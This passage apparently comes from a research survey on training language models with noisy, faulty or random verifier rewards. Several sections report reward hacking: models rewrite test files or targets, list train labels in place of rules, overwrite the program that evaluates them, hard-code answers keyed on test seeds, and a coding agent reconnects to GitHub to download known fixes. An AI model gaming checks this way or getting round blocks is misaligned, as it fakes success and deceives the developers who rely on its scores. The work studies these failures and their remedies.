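This largely explains the conflict with the two reassuring studies. When an experimenter inverts the verdicts on a problem, all wrong answers earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour any one mistake. In Plesner and colleagues' runs, the same problem would also usually get correct verdicts the next time. A wrong answer key, however, rewards one particular mistake every time the problem comes up. Zhu and Kang argue that such repeated errors are closer to practice, where most verifiers are deterministic. They also found losses of 5.7 to 12.1 points from human labelling errors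 in database queries.

A wrong label does the most harm when the policy can produce it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) therefore divides wrong labels into active ones, which the policy can produce when sampled, and inactive ones, which it cannot. GRPO reinforces the wrong answer when the label is active, but skips the problem when the label is inactive because every response receives zero reward.

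Even active labels do not always do serious damage. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced labels with the model's own most common wrong answer and found results close to clean training with up to 30 per cent wrong labels. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since Zhu and Kang also found only a small loss at 10 per cent, and Rahman and colleagues trained only on problems that the model could sometimes solve. The outcome depended on the model and the subject. Llama on mathematics and Qwen on graph problems did clearly worse once half the labels were wrong. Llama's training reward rose almost identically however many labels were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorising them.

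### How much the training budget explains

Some studies find large losses even from random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues, in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026), flipped rewards independently and lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model and setting. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty and without clipping, the usual limit on how strongly one update can change the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. Rad and colleagues' prediction that random noise only slows learning assumes unlimited training without a KL penalty. These losses therefore do not refute it, but they mean it offers little reassurance to a developer with a fixed budget.

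*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* examines whether more computing power can make up for a noisy verifier. In experiments on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, sampling more responses per problem brought sharply diminishing returns and did not close the gap with training on a noise-free verifier. This result tests Rad and colleagues' prediction only indirectly, because sampling more responses differs from training for more steps.

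The GSM8K study also found that false negatives did more harm than false positives, while Rad and colleagues found the reverse on Python problems. Their measure of signal strength, J/σ, may explain the difference. The table compares a 50% false-negative rate with a 50% false-positive rate.

| Policy's accuracy | J/σ with false negatives | J/σ with false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
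| 90% | 1.0 | 2.3 |

False positives weaken the training signal more when the policy is usually wrong, and false negatives weaken it more when the policy is usually right. Rad and colleagues' policies never solved much more than a fifth of their problems, so false positives should have hurt them more. OLMo's results on the decimal sums also fit this explanation, because OLMo reached high accuracy and random false negatives hurt it more. Qwen's results do not fit, although the difference was only 1.9 points.

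### What small models and artificial errors leave untested

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and the policies rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters. The tasks are short, and each planted error usually has a single, simple trigger, whereas real verifiers can have several weaknesses at once that may interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" error with one that rejects English, Qwen avoided the trigger by writing in Chinese and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

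The phrase experiments also covered only triggers that the base model already produced in at least one response in twenty. They cannot show how training would affect an exploit that takes many deliberate steps, such as finding and altering the tests. A small policy has to produce a trigger by chance before GRPO can reinforce it. A more capable one might work out how the verifier operates and exploit it on purpose, and the exploit's frequency before training would then be a poor guide to the risk.

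## Training runs on the tests and answer checkers in actual use

Verifiers in everyday use make errors that nobody added on purpose. Audits show that most errors by answer checkers for mathematics are rejections of right answers, while most errors by unit tests for code are acceptances of wrong programs. Both kinds of error depend on what the response contains, so the reassuring results for random noise may not apply to them.

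### Right answers that the checker rejects

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, counted wrong rejections without asking anyone to judge an answer. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so a checker that rejects a rewrite is wrong. The four checkers in the audit accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites. Two of them were different settings of the same software library, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on half of the cases. In the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures. The percentages measure how fragile the checkers are rather than how often they err during training, because models do not write all these variants equally often.

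The audit also found false positives from one checker, which accepts any number within 0.01 per cent of the right answer. When the right answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one. When the right answer was smaller, it rejected them all. This is a naturally occurring version of the planted error that stalled learning on decimal sums, though few mathematics problems have answers that large.

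*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best figures for real responses. The team collected 226,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, all of which a common rule-based checker, the Prime Verifier, had rejected. Two language models rechecked each answer, and both marked 38.5 per cent of these rejected answers as right. A manual check of 200 of those found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. Other studies measure the share of right answers that such rules reject. The rules that Huang and colleagues tested rejected 14 per cent of right answers in mathematics, and Gupta and Joshi report between 42 and 65 per cent in general science.

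To measure how rejecting right answers affects training, Xu and colleagues ran GRPO on 5,000 hard problems with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. About a fifth of all responses were right answers that the Prime Verifier rejected. Early in training, the verifier accepted no answers for 50 per cent of the problems, while the language models checking the same responses accepted none for 35 per cent. For the 15 per cent of problems that make up the difference, the policy had produced at least one right answer, but all eight responses got zero reward, so it learned nothing from them.

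Their remedy, TinyV, is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks every rejected answer and adds an overhead of about 6 per cent to training. It raised the average over four benchmarks from 51.8 to 54.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2 to 60.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the gain came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues assembled from problems with hard-to-check answers, where accuracy rose from 58.6 to 68.7 per cent. The average over the other three rose only from 49.5 to 49.7 per cent, though the Prime Verifier marked those three and may have missed some of the improvement. But Xu and colleagues picked training problems on which the checker was known to fail, so false negatives probably do less harm in an ordinary run. On this evidence, false negatives slow training and somewhat lower the accuracy it reaches, but they don't teach the policy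 anything wrong.

### Wrong programs that the tests accept

Unit tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises often used for training, has about three tests per exercise. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran about a hundred additional tests on an untrained model's programs that had passed the original ones, and 15.3 per cent of these programs failed. HumanEval, a similar benchmark, has the same weakness. According to Gupta and Joshi, running about 80 times as many tests lowered models' measured pass rates by as much as 29 per cent.

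Larger programming tasks are harder to test. SWE-bench Verified pairs real bug reports from open-source projects with the developers' fixes. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write changes that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, then ran each change that passed and compared its behaviour with that of the real fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found a change that passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix for 22.4 per cent of 49 tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8 per cent. The rate depends on the model writing the changes as well as on the tests. A change that behaves differently is also not always wrong, and for Sonnet 5.5 the difference appeared on an input mentioned in the bug report in only 21.8 per cent of tasks.

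Rajan's attackers were trying to cheat, so Rajan also checked how often wrong solutions pass tests when nobody has asked for cheating. The 873 solutions examined had been used to train an open coding agent because they passed the tests. A language model reviewed the suspicious ones and judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 to be wrong fixes. In a second training set, the figure was 5.4 per cent. One of the wrong fixes checked for the random seeds used by the test and returned prepared answers from a table. No human reviewed these judgements, and other model reviews of the first set gave rates between 6.4 and 10.5 per cent.

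Stricter tests can also reject correct fixes. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the false fixes, 61.9 per cent of the new tests also rejected the developers' own fix. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least 59.4 per cent of which had tests that rejected correct solutions.

### Inflated reward without a measurable loss

Zhang studied how training on weak tests affects a policy. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparison and the criterion for success before collecting the data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on 250 MBPP exercises, using the original tests in five runs and the additional tests in five others, then scored both sets of policies on 292 new exercises with the additional tests.

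The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward, but on the new exercises the policies trained with the stricter tests were ahead by only 0.20 points. The statistical upper limit on that lead was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. However, all the policies improved by only about two points on the new exercises, so a loss of 0.75 would still be more than a third of that improvement.

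About 15 per cent of the programs that earned reward from the original tests failed the additional ones. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these failures and confirmed that 48 per cent of the programs were wrong. Most of the rest failed because of other problems, such as faulty additional tests or invalid inputs. The undeserved reward was concentrated on exercises where the audit before training had found a leak. On those exercises, 45.9 per cent of rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1 per cent elsewhere.

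The policy did not learn to exploit these leaks. The share of undeserved rewards was 14.5 per cent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, though for one of them a moderate rise could have gone undetected. Untrained models already made the same mistakes on most of the affected exercises. On the exercise with the largest persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on a particular way to exploit the leak.

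A likely reason is that there was no general trick to learn. An incorrect program that passes the tests for one exercise earns nothing on the next, whereas the planted trigger word "Certainly" had earned reward on every problem. The result may not extend to longer tasks, which offer more opportunities for exploits. Rajan mentions one project, Arctic-SWE, that strengthened the tests for large programming tasks and reported better results from training.

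### Lists in place of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a task where one trick works on every problem. The model receives descriptions of several trains, some labelled eastbound and others westbound, and has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual checker tests whether the rule gives those same trains the right labels. A model can therefore pass by listing the label of each train, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound".

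To catch this, Helff and colleagues built a second checker that renames the trains and cars in the problem. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because there is no longer a train 0. They trained Olmo-3-7B, an open model, for about 500 steps with each checker, keeping everything else the same.

With the usual checker, the proxy reward and the true reward, as measured by the renaming checker, rose together until about step 250. The true reward then levelled off while the proxy reward kept rising, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. When the renaming checker supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run with each checker, but the contrast is large and the cause is clear. However, the renaming checker closes only this loophole. It would still accept a long rule that identifies each train by its colours and cargo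 without explaining anything.

Released models also list labels. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5 models on the hardest 250 problems. The last column is the sum of the two before it, which is the score the usual checker would give.

| Model | Found a real rule | Passed by listing | Apparent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
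| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano would rank first under the usual checker, although it found the fewest real rules. It did not list labels on any of the 250 easiest problems. GPT-5 mini listed labels more often when it had more time to reason.

Helff and colleagues link the behaviour to reinforcement learning because models such as GPT-4o and Ministral never listed labels. This comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment, since OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained its models, and several models trained with reinforcement learning never listed labels either. Two Olmo models allow a closer comparison. Olmo-3 32B listed labels on none of 1,000 problems, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, listed them on 13.

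### Tests that the model can rewrite

Unlike the preceding experiments, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) let the policy alter the verifier. The task is to combine some numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. The policy receives one file with the numbers, the target and a space for its solution, and a second file with the test, and it must return both. The proxy reward depends on whether the returned test passes, and the true reward on whether the solution reaches the original target with the original numbers.

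Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone. Two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and their true reward levelled off when the cheating began. The other six got better at the arithmetic. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct usually cheated by changing the target. For example, when asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it calculated 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and replaced the 57 in the file with 175.

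Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues did this for the models that had not cheated, using 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. As is common, they kept every solution that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of these solutions, or fewer than 190, had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it could not find an answer.

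These few examples were enough to lead Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to cheat during reinforcement learning. Both hardly cheated after fine-tuning, but began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. At the peak, they cheated in 80 to 90 per cent of their responses, and their true reward fell. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test so that it always passed, a method that also appears in o4-mini's solutions. Llama-3.1-8B had the same training but almost never cheated.

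When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78 out of 1. Filtering by test result could not have removed those examples, because they had passed the test. Developers need an independent way to check the solutions, but they need to use it only once, before reinforcement learning starts.

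The share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. In a separate experiment with sets of 2,000 examples, Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating in about 80 per cent of responses when 100 of the examples (5 per cent) showed cheating. The larger set had nearly twice as many cheating examples, mixed with a much larger number of honest ones, and after training on it the same model cheated less than 20 per cent of the time.

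Cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models a few of the tests and used another language model to identify solutions written only to pass them. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated in this way rose from 3 per cent before any of this training to 38 per cent afterwards. These solutions typically returned the expected outputs instead of altering the test, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than one way of editing a file.

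Countdown-Code makes cheating unusually easy, because the model has to return the test file anyway. Developers can prevent this exploit by making the tests read-only.

### Solutions that the model can download

Training on real software offers less obvious ways to game the reward. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes training a coding agent on bugs that developers had already fixed in public GitHub projects. The fixes were available online, and sometimes also in the version history of the agent's own copy of the project. The team took the usual precaution of deleting the links and history entries that led to later versions.

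This was not enough, because later in training the agent found new ways to get the fixes, such as reconnecting its copy to GitHub or downloading the project again. The agent needed the internet for legitimate work such as installing software, so instead of cutting it off, the team blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a tool for network access, and told the agent why the command had failed. They then read the agent's attempts and concluded that the block had "effectively eliminated" the cheating.

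The report tracks scores on SWE-bench Verified during training with and without the block. Without it, a rising score is poor evidence of better programming, because the benchmark's bugs also have public fixes. Testing on a separate benchmark does not help if it has the same flaw as the training tasks. With the block, the agent learned to work longer on each problem, and its average number of steps rose from 50 to 130. The released model, which combines this agent's skills with those of several others, scored between 70.6 and 71.3 per cent on the benchmark, depending on the software that ran it. The block therefore did not prevent a strong result. But a keyword rule stops only the methods its designers anticipated, and the evidence that it worked is the team's own reading of the attempts.

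### When undeserved reward does harm

| Training run | Source of undeserved reward | Works across tasks? | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, original MBPP tests | Wrong programs that the tests miss | No | Rose almost as much as with stricter tests |
| Helff and colleagues, usual checker | Listing the labels | Yes | Levelled off around step 250 |
| Khalifa and colleagues, six models without cheating examples | Editing the files | Yes, but the models did not learn it | Rose |
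| Khalifa and colleagues, two Qwen models with 1.2 per cent cheating examples | Editing the files | Yes | Fell |

These outcomes seem to depend on whether the policy can find an exploit that works on many tasks. The size of the initial error does not explain them. Zhang's policies received undeserved reward from the start, in about 15 per cent of rewarded cases, but lost little or no honest performance. The two Qwen models received almost no undeserved reward at the start and lost most of their honest performance.

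Whether a policy learns to edit the test depends partly on how often it tries. Khalifa and colleagues sampled 256 responses per step, eight for each of 32 problems. A policy that edits the test once in 1,000 responses would do so about once every four steps, which gives GRPO plenty to reinforce. A policy that does it once in a million would need about 3,900 steps on average, far longer than the run. This may be why so few cheating examples made such a difference. For Qwen2.5-7B, the arithmetic was equally hard with and without those examples, so a shortage of honest reward cannot explain why it cheated in only one case.

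Once the policy has found an exploit, training does reinforce it more strongly when honest reward is scarce. In a group of eight responses, a single cheating response has an advantage of +2.65 if the other seven fail. If four of the others solve the problem honestly, its advantage is only +0.77, the same as theirs. The results for released models fit this pattern, since the models listed labels most often on the hardest problems. Gupta and Joshi describe models that could overwrite the program that evaluated them. Early attempts failed and the models stopped trying for a while, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when honest reward was scarce. Phi-4-mini ended up cheating 99.9 per cent of the time.

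A scarcity of honest solutions is not enough on its own, however. On the MBPP exercises where every passing program in Zhang's initial audit had failed the additional tests, only 14.9 per cent of the groups with both passing and failing programs contained an honest solution, compared with 98.8 per cent on exercises without leaks. Yet across the training set, the share of groups in which only wrong programs passed did not grow.

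No experiment has varied both factors while keeping the model and the task the same, so this explanation rests on comparing runs that differ in many other ways. The explanation also implies that a verifier can become unsafe as the policy improves. Zhang's audit tested 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and predicted quite accurately where undeserved reward would appear during training, because the model already made those errors. A similar audit would probably have missed the downloads in the Qwen Team's run, because they appeared only after the agent had become more capable.

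## Training on random, wrong or self-generated rewards

A random reward can serve as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. If a coin toss decides whether a response earns reward, the reward carries no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must have another cause. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that when the tosses are independent of the prompts, the responses and the earlier course of training, changing the answer key would not affect the probability of any training run. We should therefore credit a genuine reward only with the improvement it produces beyond that of a random one.

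### What a coin toss achieved

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this control to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model specialised for mathematics. Each run used GRPO for 300 steps with 16 responses per problem and no KL penalty, and only the reward differed between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500.

| What earned reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
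|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| The same, but only on problems where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Correct rewards thus raised the score only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. The same worthless rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than all the models tested, they changed Qwen's scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

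Only the random reward carries no information about whether an answer is correct. The wrong labels were answers the model often gave, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to correct, so training on them rewarded largely sound reasoning. Zhu and Kang rechecked such labels and found that some were correct.

### Habits the model already had

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9 per cent of those problems right, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5 per cent, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

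Much of the improvement did not require training. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen begin each solution with a statement that it would use Python, its score rose to 64.4 per cent. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team found an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, almost as much as the random rewards had.

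The starting score of 49.4 per cent therefore understates what the untrained model could do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise this objection to several reported gains and argue that a trained model should at least beat an untrained model that has a few worked examples in its prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen did much better without the chat template, the markers that present a prompt as part of a conversation. Most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model up to that level.

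With correct rewards, but not with random ones, the model's use of code rose at first and then declined as its solutions in ordinary language became more accurate. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that correct rewards taught the model something new.

### Whether clipping favours old habits

Random rewards do not favour Python, so some other part of the training must. With random rewards, GRPO's advantages average zero, so their effects should cancel out over many updates. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping upsets this balance. In their setup, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability is 20 per cent above its level when the response was sampled, but it can still make the token less likely. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so tokens that are already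 likely avoid this downward bias and tend to become more likely.

Without clipping, random rewards brought no reliable improvement in 650 steps, though some runs improved by chance. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* keeps this explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment several times and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy sometimes declined with clipping and often rose without it. They also found that the upper clipping limit affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

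That calculation is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares the sizes of the ordinary signal and the bias but ignores their directions. Under random rewards, the ordinary signal is noise that changes direction from update to update, while the bias accumulates in one direction. If the noise in successive updates is independent, its total grows with the square root of the number of updates, so a steady bias one-seventeenth as large would match it after 17² = 289 updates. The conflicting runs are better evidence against clipping as the main cause.

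Clipping consistently lowered the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over different responses. But lower entropy is not enough to explain the gains in accuracy, because accuracy also rose in runs where entropy increased and stalled in one where entropy fell.

### Whether strong models benefit more

Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a model that already solves most of its training problems. Suppose n of the G responses to a problem are right. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a perfect verifier would give the right responses a combined advantage of n(G − n)/G. Random rewards change this by an amount with

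average loss = n(G − n)/G

variance = n(G − n)/4G

With 16 responses, the variance is 1 if half are right and about 0.44 if 14 are right, which fits the smoother curves of stronger models, but it is also about 0.44 if only two are right. The average loss equals the whole advantage that a perfect verifier would have given, so right answers gain nothing on average, however strong the model. Chen and colleagues add that in stronger models less of the damage comes from rewarding wrong answers. Even so, the formulas explain why training is stable better than why accuracy should rise.

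In their experiments, random rewards also improved R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the effect is not confined to Qwen. In one run without clipping, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, before training broke down. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve comparably, so having seen the test problems is not enough to produce the effect. Contamination could still have caused the Llama model's gain, because Chen and colleagues say that both its base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

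### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues tested for contamination by giving models the first 60 per cent of each benchmark problem and counting how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (school competition problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
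| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. It could hardly have done this without having seen the problems before. The placebo gains fit this explanation, since they were large on MATH-500 and small on AIME 2025.

However, a model can recognise a problem without remembering its answer. Shao and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change. This accuracy could come from a memorised method, but not from memorised answers.

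Wu and colleagues then trained on problems that no model could have seen. Their generator, RandomCalculation, builds arithmetic expressions from the whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. Because the answers are long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, the correct reward gives partial credit. For an answer a and a true value b it is

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

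With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on expressions with five and ten operations. By the end, it scored higher than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts, even though the untrained model had more attempts. Random rewards and rewards for common wrong answers produced at most small, unstable gains on the shorter expressions, which faded on the longer ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones quickly ruined performance.

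Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment supports this, but it also changes the kind of problem, and long decimal arithmetic may offer less room for the habits that help on word problems. The scores are also hard to read as accuracy because they include partial credit. An answer of 40 earns 0.4 when the true value is 50.

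### Looking for recall inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers in the network's internal activity. They first measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong labels, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, but the perplexity of the full text, including the problem, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both measures rose.

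They then copied activations from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see which layers restored the newly correct answers. Copying worked well up to layer 20 and then failed abruptly at layer 21. From this and other measurements, they concluded that the model retrieves answers in layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening selected neurons in those layers raised or lowered accuracy on benchmarks they considered contaminated.

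These interventions are good evidence that the layers matter for the gain, but weaker evidence that the gain is recall. Yan and colleagues counted every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorised, which would include questions it had merely learned to answer more reliably. MinervaMath, one of the two benchmarks they treated as contaminated, also shows almost no contamination in Wu and colleagues' test, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4 per cent of its problems.

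### Gains on problems nobody had seen

Mao and colleagues found large gains from random rewards on freshly generated word problems, and contamination cannot fully explain those gains. They used OLMo-2 7B, whose developers published copies of the model from many stages of its original training.

At the end of general pretraining, the model solved 2.5 per cent of the problems. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. The developers then continued training on a smaller, curated mixture of text. After 5 billion tokens of it, the model started at 13.5 per cent, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average, with four of the eight runs reaching between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. But across twelve copies of the model from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

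Mao and colleagues also trained the copies from just before and just after this transition on the same responses with the same random rewards. On responses written by the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier copy gained 0.6. On responses written by the later copy, the later copy gained 13.7 points and the earlier copy gained 2.9. Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for the difference between the copies, because it depends on how many responses are right, and that was the same for both. Chance might account for part of the difference, since one of the 16 runs behind the 4.5-point average ended at 80.0 per cent and contributed 4.2 of those points.

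In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. Without the instruction, no score exceeded 23 per cent. A model cannot learn arithmetic from meaningless problems, so the successful runs must have changed how it used abilities it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that training may only have made the model produce answers more reliably.

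On current evidence, contamination probably explains much of Qwen's gain on older benchmarks, and useful habits such as writing code probably explain some of the rest. Neither explains why random updates improve answers to new problems in some runs. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### Rewards for format alone

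Rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 13.8 points, but the gain disappeared when Shao and colleagues gave the reward only to responses without Python. The format reward had raised the score by encouraging the model to use Python in its responses.

A small experiment posted on an internet forum shows that the same kind of reward can do harm. The first run trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems and rewarded only the use of prescribed answer tags. Within 100 steps, the share of responses with the tags rose from 43.8 to 100 per cent, while accuracy fell from 22.8 to 2.5 per cent. In a second run, where correctness made up 70 per cent of the reward and format 30 per cent, tag use and accuracy both improved, with accuracy rising from 25.8 to 32.5 per cent. Each result comes from one run of a very small model, but the fall in accuracy in the first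 is too large to be measurement noise. As with Egashira and colleagues' trigger words, the outcome seems to depend on which problem-solving method appears alongside the rewarded feature.

### Rewards from the model's own answers

Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), the best-known method of rewarding agreement with the majority answer, trains a model on the test questions without their answers. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. At the start of training, only 37 per cent of the majority answers were correct, but 92 per cent of the rewards matched those that the correct answers would have given.

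Both figures can be true because a vote that picks a wrong majority answer still correctly rejects other wrong answers. Suppose all eight responses are wrong, with two giving 17 and the other six giving six different answers. The vote rewards the two 17s and rejects the rest, so six of the eight rewards are correct, but GRPO reinforces 17. Whenever the majority answer is wrong, every response that earns reward is wrong, however high the share of correct rewards.

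The TTRL result also comes from a contaminated benchmark and a model whose starting score depends heavily on the prompt. Shao and colleagues found that TTRL worked consistently on Qwen2.5 but often brought no gain on other models.

Other methods reward confidence. One sets the reward for each response to the average log-probability of its tokens, so text the policy was already likely to produce gets a higher reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed a range of voting and confidence rewards and concluded that they all sharpen the model's initial preferences. If a model answers 12 in 40 per cent of its attempts at a problem and 15 in 35 per cent, training moves it towards always answering 12. Its accuracy then rises from 40 per cent towards 100 if 12 is right, but falls from 35 per cent towards zero if 15 is right.

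In He and colleagues' experiments, performance rose and then fell with every such method. According to Gupta and Joshi, even the most stable settings collapsed by about step 1,000. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another study they cite, accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent as the training reward rose.

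The timing of the collapse depended more on the model than on training settings, so He and colleagues propose using the number of steps before collapse as a quick test of how well a model will respond to ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on small sets of problems, as in test-time training, did not cause collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong.

Average accuracy can hide earlier damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of three models in which self-generated rewards left average accuracy flat or improved it, yet the models lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7 per cent. In another study, supplying correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

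### Which earlier results this puts in doubt

The most doubtful results are score gains by Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. Lv and colleagues obtained a large gain with partly flipped rewards, but this is weak evidence that a model can learn to reason from noisy rewards. Qwen2.5-7B had probably seen many of the MATH-500 problems, and such contamination can make a bad reward look harmless. Cheng and colleagues obtained a ten-point gain with Qwen2.5-Math-7B from process rewards alone, but the information in those rewards may likewise explain little of the gain.

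Differences between two runs of the same model are more reliable, because both runs start with the same memorised material. The drop in performance that Zhu and Kang measured with wrong labels is therefore still meaningful. Gains of two or three points from a better verifier, such as those Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues reported, are less certain, because better recall or a lucky run could produce a difference of that size.

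Contamination does not explain the collapses, since remembering answers cannot drive accuracy to zero. It also does not undermine Egashira and colleagues' experiments, which used freshly generated sums. Rad and colleagues' Python experiment included a control in which the rewards carried no information. Accuracy barely rose in that control, so most of the improvement with correct rewards came from the reward.

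R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME 2024, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained only 10 on the same problems when trained with random rewards. But R1-Zero started from a different and far larger model, and only a random-reward run on that model could show how much of R1-Zero's gain came from the reward.

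## Comparing models before and after training: coverage, transfer and sound reasoning

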